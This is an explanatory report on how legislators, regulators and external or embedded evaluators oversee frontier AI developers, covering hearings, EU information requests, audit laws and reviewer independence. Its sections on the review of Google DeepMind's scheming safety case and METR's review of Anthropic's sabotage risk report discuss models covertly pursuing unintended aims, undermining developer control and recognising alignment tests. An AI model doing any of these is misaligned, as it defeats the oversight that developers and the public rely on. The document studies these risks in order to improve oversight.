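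Members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He added that the company now monitored training runs in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The state government can check the timing of that alert against its own records.

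Anthropic's evidence was harder to weigh. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The committee would also need to know what share of the models' activity those transcripts covered and how often the search misses a breach. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by hiding records of known breaches among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

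The Sydney hearing produced more detail than the New York hearing, probably because the members in Sydney asked about an event that both sides had records of. "Why did you wait four weeks to tell us?" is harder to answer with a general assurance than "How dangerous is AI?"

### London: a split over binding rules

The Commons committee sent ten questions to each company on 22 September, three weeks before its hearing. According to Infobae, the subjects included compulsory safety tests, the access that the UK AI Security Institute should have to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of directors who approve a release.

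The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, put their evidence to the companies immediately afterwards, and questioned officials last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The companies could see what their critics had alleged, but had little time to prepare a reply.

Their positions on regulation differed:

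- Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough.
- Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reporting.
- Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said that his company's priority was standards, and did not endorse a binding framework.
- Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors.

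Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose these differences and show that nobody could rely on self-regulation, so the session was partly advocacy. The differences still matter because Parliament can no longer assume that the whole industry will accept a rule because one company does.

A committee could also learn from comparing the hearings. Eight days earlier in New York, Google's Alice Friend had supported a comprehensive federal framework for AI risks. That may be consistent with Larter's answer, since a framework could consist mainly of standards, but someone should ask Google which parts it wants to be binding.

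Some of the companies' promises were less firm than they sounded. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would act if a body such as MI5 or the AI Security Institute had evidence that a model was dangerous. OpenAI could pause the model's training or withhold it, and Anthropic would withdraw it. But Anthropic's promise applies only if the evidence is convincing, and Anthropic would presumably judge that itself. Both companies also said that they do not fully control models running on other companies' infrastructure, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported.

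The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no power to halt a release and no independent checks on companies' safety claims. The developers had all told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. The evidence showed that they used different thresholds and judged their own compliance, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new law and a regulator that can pause risky training and prohibit a release.

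### What the UK institute can and cannot do

Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, told the Commons committee that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one it considered dangerous. The institute does not certify, approve or reject models. When MPs asked Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole regime was voluntary, she said it was for the moment.

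A company that says "the UK institute tested our model" has told the public only that testing took place. The institute may have found serious problems, and the company may have fixed some or none of them.

The institute can't count on testing every model either. In September it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Accounts of the reason differ, though they could both be true. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October the minister said the institute was again testing the latest generation of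 models, but he did not list them all.

Parliament had tried earlier to find out which companies were cooperating, through a written question in January on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their newest models before release. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Naming the models tested would have revealed no trade secrets once those models were on sale, and would have shown MPs the gaps in testing.

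The voluntary arrangement has produced results, according to the government. Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, said that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led companies to change models before release. Companies may also be more candid with testers who can't punish them, as pilots are with NASA. This is a good argument for the Commons committee's proposal to keep the new regulator separate from the institute, but a weaker one for leaving access voluntary, because candour doesn't help testers if a company withholds its model.

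Testers are also accountable. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

### Why hearings often produce reassurance

At the London hearing, Booth-Smith said of Anthropic's released models that "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". Duff Gordon said that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom", and cited the company's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both quotations come from LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The witnesses may have been sincere, but MPs could do little with such answers.

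At least six of the eight witnesses that companies sent to the hearings in New York and London worked in policy. Policy staff know the company's position and usually explain it well, but they did not run the tests and may be unable to say what results would have changed the company's decision.

Hearings also leave little time for each answer. Suppose a committee of 11 members, the size of the Commons committee, questions four companies for 90 minutes. Each member gets about eight minutes, or two minutes per company, including the question. A witness can fill two minutes with background. Politicians leave even less time for answers when they use their turn to make a speech.

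Members also need a written commitment from the company. Before the New York hearing, OpenAI wrote to the council that it tests models for dangerous capabilities, strengthens security and monitors for failures of its safeguards. A company with poor tests could truthfully say all of this. In London, Duff Gordon said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't refuse enough". A member who knew that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in one set of tests could have asked for the new model's rate and the lowest rate OpenAI would have accepted.

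A witness who promises to find out the answer to a question can often avoid giving it, because the committee moves on. The Commons committee has tried to prevent this by leaving its inquiry open, and says it will track commitments and return to unanswered questions.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

A regulator can ask for documents that a hearing does not provide. The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

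Sources disagree about the date of the requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests can't all date from 29 August, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests.

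Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against theft and other threats, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor them after release. It has not named the recipients. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies for a summary of their training data and an account of how they comply with copyright law. These companies had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

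The informal talks had gone on for a year. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, calls the office's approach in that period very cooperative. The office sent formal demands to developers that stayed away, while those that took part could expect a conversation. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early, as long as the office also sends cooperative companies formal demands when it needs documents from them.

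Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", a company that ignores one or answers misleadingly risks a fine. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough, the office can test the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict it.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the year's incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

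Both companies had told the Commission about some incidents in July. The Commission still had to ask for the number, which suggests that their notices had not given it a full count, although new cases had also come to light since then. The question about monitoring is the most valuable of the four because the office could learn from the answer about a problem before it causes an incident.

A formal answer is still the company's own account. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, argues that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Reading the answers also takes a lot of time. If 30 companies each sent 500 pages, one person reading 100 pages a day would need 150 working days. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually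 Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office can compare the answers with information from other sources. It has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If a customer says that a model's monitoring was off for a week and the developer's answer does not mention this, the office knows to ask the developer about it.

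### The case for and against closed briefings

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was then withholding Mythos Preview from public release because the model could find and exploit security flaws so quickly.

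The argument for privacy is strong in such a case. Congress needs to know which kinds of system are vulnerable, but that information would also help attackers. In private, a company can also show officials the results for an unreleased model without alerting its competitors. In a public hearing, it would have to leave out the evidence its judgement depends on.

Outside experts can't correct what a company says in a private briefing if they never hear it. The company can describe a risk as serious in private and manageable in public, and people who attended may be unable to point out the difference. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter, dated 10 August, urging the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

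Regular private contact also increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. A House of Lords committee warned the British government about capture in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), when developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. An institute that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason to avoid annoying them.

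Jobs can also lead to capture. In September 2025 ACOBA, a British advisory body, considered the risks of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak taking a paid post at Anthropic (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025). A year later, Matt Clifford took a lobbying role at the company while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister, the chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made beforehand. Both appointments give outsiders a reason to doubt judgements that officials reach in private, even sound ones, though neither is evidence that an official has favoured Anthropic.

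Private advice sometimes becomes public later, but the recipient decides how much. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. MPs could better examine the reasons for this carefully qualified judgement if they had the whole letter.

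An overseer can keep most of the benefit of a closed briefing and reduce the harm by publishing when it took place, who attended, what subjects it covered, and which documents the company showed. Members from more than one party should attend. The company should also confirm in writing that nothing it said in private would change its public conclusion. If it can't, the public conclusion is wrong and the company should correct it, even if the reasons have to stay secret.

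### A protocol for hearings

Nearly every part of a better procedure already exists somewhere.

1. **Each company submits a written safety judgement two weeks before the hearing.** It should give the scope, probability, confidence, strongest doubt and dissent, as in the invented example for version 2.1. Members can then spend their time on the weak points.
2. **The company sends someone who signed it.** The committee needs both the technical lead who vouches for the evidence and the executive who approved the release. A policy expert can sit beside them.
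3. **Every company gets the same core questions.** In September 2025 the UK Treasury Committee wrote to six technology firms about AI in finance, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance* (2025) reported, and the Treasury Committee (2025) published replies about three weeks later.
4. **Witnesses take questions "on notice" if they can't answer them.** This means that they reply in writing by a fixed date. The Commons science committee gave the minister 14 days to answer its letter about ARIA, and said in advance that it would publish the response.
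5. **The committee hears dissent first.** London's order of witnesses is a good model. Former employees may be out of date or unusually critical, so members should also ask the company who inside it disagreed with the judgement and why.
6. **Hazardous detail goes to a closed session,** with the published record described above.
7. **The committee publishes corrections beside the original evidence.** The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page for another inquiry lists a witness's clarification that arrived 17 days after the hearing.

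The written judgement would allow much sharper questions than the ones the companies faced in October.

| Subject in October | Question with the written judgement in hand |
|---|---|
| How large is the risk of catastrophe? | "You estimate 0.3% to 2% over six months. Which input are you least sure of, and what is the result if it is ten times worse?" |
| How would a kill switch work? | "Which copies of this model can you shut down yourselves, how long does it take, and when did you last try?" |
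| Would you withdraw a dangerous model? | "What evidence would be enough, who decides, and how soon would users lose access?" |
| Are your released models safe? | "Which test result would have made you delay this release?" |

The protocol has drawbacks. Lawyers would help to write the judgement and would try to make it less informative. A signature could also make a technical witness a scapegoat for an executive's decision, which is another reason to require both the witness and the executive. A city council or a foreign parliament may have no practical way to make a chief executive attend.

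Committees can partly make up for weak powers by working together. The three committees in October could have agreed on five common questions and published the answers side by side. A company would then have to explain why it had answered one committee but refused another, and if it gave two different answers, it would have to correct one of them.

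## Independent review and evaluators inside the company

An overseer such as a parliamentary committee usually can't check whether the risk from a model is really "very low". An external reviewer, meaning a person or body outside the developer that examines its safety report or the evidence behind it, can do some of that checking. The overseer must then decide how far to trust the reviewer, which is easier because a reviewer can publish its methods, what it was able to see and who paid for the work.

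A favourable review is weak evidence that a judgement is sound if the reviewer rarely objects to anything. Suppose an overseer thinks that 20% of safety judgements are unsound. If a reviewer objects to 80% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones, its approval lowers the chance that a judgement is unsound from 20% to about 5%. If it objects to only 20% of the unsound ones, and still to 10% of the sound ones, its approval lowers that chance only to about 18%.

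### Four levels of review

| What the reviewer does | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the safety report | Undefined terms, gaps in the argument, premises without support | Mistakes in the data |
| Sees the evidence behind the report | Summaries that don't match the data, weak methods, unjustified redactions | Evidence that the developer did not hand over |
| Reruns the tests or adds its own | Wrong scores, abilities that the developer failed to draw out | Problems in training or in the company's procedures |
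| Works inside the company | Events during training and internal use, doubts among staff | Anything that the developer has put off limits |

The audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe mostly concerns access to the model. Reviewers also need access to records and people, and can have one kind of access without the other. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it use two versions of the model and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR could therefore take its own measurements, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post reporting them.

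The EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous. A developer that writes "external experts reviewed our assessment" could be describing the review in any row of the table.

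### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled people, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
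2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so it can't cause severe harm in this way.

Better tests can strengthen only the second step. If the first step is wrong, the conclusion does not follow, no matter how badly the model does on the tests.

Six reviewers with backgrounds in AI and safety engineering examined this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months across the group. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

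The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns. Together, they then checked its scope and logic, worked out how a model used inside the company could lead to severe harm, and weighed the evidence for each claim. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

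Some of the gaps the reviewers found were undefined terms, such as "severe harm" and "internal deployment". They also couldn't tell whether the claim applied to the model alone or to the model with its tools and memory, or whether it covered harm from scheming combined with human misuse. Google DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but had not tied that period to anything measurable.

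The most serious gap was in the first step of the argument. Google DeepMind reasoned that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding notice, and that the same would be true of a model under similar oversight. It said it supported this with "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph in which the company said such oversight had worked in the past, and they called this an intuitive analogy.

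The reviewers also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code. In both cases the ordinary checks failed, so nobody had to hide anything. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the minimum for severe harm.

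Google DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". That claim has no exception for accidents, so it would not be enough for Google DeepMind to reply that these were accidents and that its safety case is about deliberate harm.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. They avoided assigning probabilities because the tests overlapped and the numbers would have been highly subjective. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence said the exercise had sharpened their thinking but its results were not directly useful.

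The reviewers found that the safety case did not show Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, but this does not mean the model was dangerous. They also judged the document by the standard for deciding whether to use a model, which was harsh if Google DeepMind meant it only as research. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit, and most developers have published nothing detailed enough to criticise in this way.

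### What the reviewers recommend

The recommendations that matter most to an overseer are these:

- Find out which decision the safety case supports, and how long the developer thinks it will stay valid.
- Work out independently how the system could cause harm, and compare the result with the developer's analysis only afterwards. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list is likely to share its blind spots.
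- Have reviewers form their own opinions before they discuss them.
- Ask the developer which part of its argument it considers weakest.
- If some evidence must stay secret, ask the developer to say that it exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible.
- Check whether staff use the safety case to understand the risk or just produce it because a rule requires it.

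The limited contact slowed the review. The reviewers spent time analysing hazards and describing the system, work that Google DeepMind may already have done but had not published. Many of the problems were clear from the first reading, and the reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material. An overseer with few staff could do the same, and commission a full review only once the developer has defined its terms.

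Reviews need to be fast because safety cases expire. The review took three months and appeared about eleven months after a safety case that was meant to last about four months. The reviewers leave open whether a faster cycle is possible. Six people working full time would do four person-months of work in about three weeks if they could divide it well, and METR has completed a comparable review in that time.

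### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR sees evidence that is not available to readers of a published report. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read an unredacted version and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions during the process.

The next review is better documented. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the unredacted report and a draft of its internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It had two main objections:

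- The model may have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make good results less reassuring. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from those tests.
- Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do without human help. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

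METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence does not exist before a release, so a regulator that wants reviews to inform the release decision should expect reviewers to be less confident than METR was, or to ask for more evidence.

Anthropic shared its report with METR on 11 February and received a draft review on 25 February. It sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two objections it had classed as significant and six minor ones, and completed its updated review the next day. METR published a list of the dropped objections, so readers can see what the review changed.

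METR dropped or softened other objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR said it found this largely reassuring, but other readers have to trust its judgement.

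### The survey of 16 employees

The staff survey shows what a reviewer can learn from the underlying evidence. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

At first, five had given a different answer. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR believed when it wrote the March review that all five had changed their answers. During its next review, which covered the part on automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

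The miscount affects one of 16 answers, and the survey had bigger problems. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it didn't check whether some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misunderstood the question too.

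METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A company could truthfully summarise this as "METR agrees with our conclusion" without mentioning the inadequate evidence. An overseer should therefore ask a reviewer both whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer's evidence supports it, since a developer that reaches the right conclusion on weak evidence may get the next one wrong.

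### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic chose five passages to redact from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, and METR commented on the choices. Anthropic justified four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought all five were reasonable, but noted that one of the four covered information that was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had shared privately.

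Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could also redact sensitive material from METR's review, and because the arrangement was a pilot, it could stop METR from publishing the review. In the March review, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. The later review had no redactions.

A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer may soften a finding to get it published. METR had some protection, since Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, and people would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Every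 reviewer could include such a statement without revealing secrets.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company is that outside testers have usually arrived too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models used only inside the company, and may depend as much on its procedures as on the model.

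Short visits are not enough either. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. They had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the investigators later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

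### What Anthropic has set up

In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

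Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations.

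Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees that "an embedded evaluator" has approved something should therefore check the evaluator's tier.

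### What OpenAI has set up

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.

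| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine control, whether they attempt it, and whether anyone could detect it | Two public reports; OpenAI chooses which staff the team can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
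| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine quoted the terms from the published announcements, so readers can check them.

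Apollo's terms restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a test was faulty, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing unverified claims as fact. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's unconfirmed account out of the report, and readers would learn only that something was missing.

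Critics also say that evaluators can't talk freely to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

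Employees also have to feel able to speak to evaluators. Before the pilots began, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything their manager has not approved.

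If Apollo started its four months when it announced the pilot, it will finish in mid-March 2027. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so Apollo's reports can influence only decisions about later models. An evaluator affects a release only if the developer waits for its findings, and OpenAI has not made its releases depend on Apollo's.

### New audit rules in the United States

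Developers can change or end all of these arrangements. Lawmakers have started to set rules for independent review, though only Illinois has made it compulsory. The table shows where things stood on 4 December 2026.

| Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois S.B. 315 | A duty on large developers to have an independent audit | Signed in July; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California S.B. 813 | A framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety and risk | Signed |
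| California A.B. 1405 | A state register of AI auditors who assess compliance with state law, with standards for their independence and integrity | Signed |
| White House accord | A promise by six companies to use outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary; the companies are due to hire them by the end of 2026 |
| California's recommendations of 18 November | Compulsory independent testing at every stage, against standards set by the state | Proposal |

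California's two new laws govern the reviewers, but the state's main AI safety law, S.B. 53, still requires large developers only to disclose how far outsiders took part. So California could have registered auditors whom no developer has to hire. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both new laws, according to Random Lengths News.

The November recommendations, which he commissioned in September, would fill that gap. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency, and limit the use of AI in designing its successors. Varona (2026) describes them as recommendations for legislation, so companies have no new duties until the legislature acts.

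The most important recommendation for reviewers may be that the state should set the safety standards. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own framework can't object if that framework is vague. If the state set the standard, an auditor could report that a company had followed its own framework fully but still failed to meet the state's standard.

The White House accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is unenforceable, and the promise to use an outside evaluator doesn't specify how much the evaluator will see. The independent committee due to review compliance by 31 January 2027 will be more useful if it asks each company whether it has hired an evaluator and also what access, time on site and publication rights the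 evaluator has.

All these rules need more reviewers than exist today. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each model needs three reviews as large as the one of Google DeepMind's safety case. That makes 90 reviews of four person-months each, or full-time work for 30 people. The cost would be small for this industry, but finding 30 people with the right skills and no ties to the companies would be harder. One contributor to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' November report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives developers' reports.

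### When the developer chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangements with its own evaluators vary. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although it does accept free use of the models. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on one client, but it could lose the business partnership. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

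Evaluators who work without pay can still depend on the developer. A non-profit that studies the most advanced models needs access to them, and the developer can refuse to renew it. A developer can also be a potential buyer of an outside company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

A reviewer can have a strong financial reason to hide a problem. As an invented example, suppose that future work for a developer is worth $10 million to a reviewer, and that reporting a serious problem raises the chance of losing that work from 10% to 50%. Reporting the problem then costs the reviewer $4 million on average. An overseer could have a second team re-examine one review in five. If that team finds a hidden problem 70% of the time, a reviewer who hides one has a 14% chance of being caught (0.2 × 0.7). The penalty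 would have to exceed about $29 million to outweigh the expected loss from reporting, and a penalty that large would bankrupt most non-profits.

Removing the developer's power over the reviewer is cheaper. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign reviewers and pay them a fixed fee from that fund, whatever they find. If the developer can't drop a reviewer, the reviewer no longer loses $4 million by being honest, and even a small risk of being caught gives it a reason to be careful. The regulator could also pay more to reviewers whose work holds up when checked.

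Companies could take a step in this direction without a new law by letting someone other than management choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report by the time it was published (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

A government can also pay for the work itself, as the UK does through its institute, though the institute can't block a release. But public money doesn't guarantee access. By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission could not use its legal powers over such models until August.

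### Where comparisons with other industries fail

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and negotiated the terms.

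Assigning reviewers by lot is also harder here than in an industry with hundreds of qualified inspectors. Only a handful of organisations can do this work, and most have already worked with the companies they would review. METR, for example, has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer who moves between competitors could also carry secrets from one to the other. Anthropic gives this risk as its reason for withholding the design of its models, and METR keeps its embedded team's work separate even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

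A more basic difficulty is checking a reviewer's work. A second inspector can check a reading of the smoke from a factory chimney by measuring it again. But if one reviewer calls the risk from a model "very low" and another calls it "low", no measurement can show who is right. If a regulator punished reviewers for disagreeing, they would learn to give the same answer.

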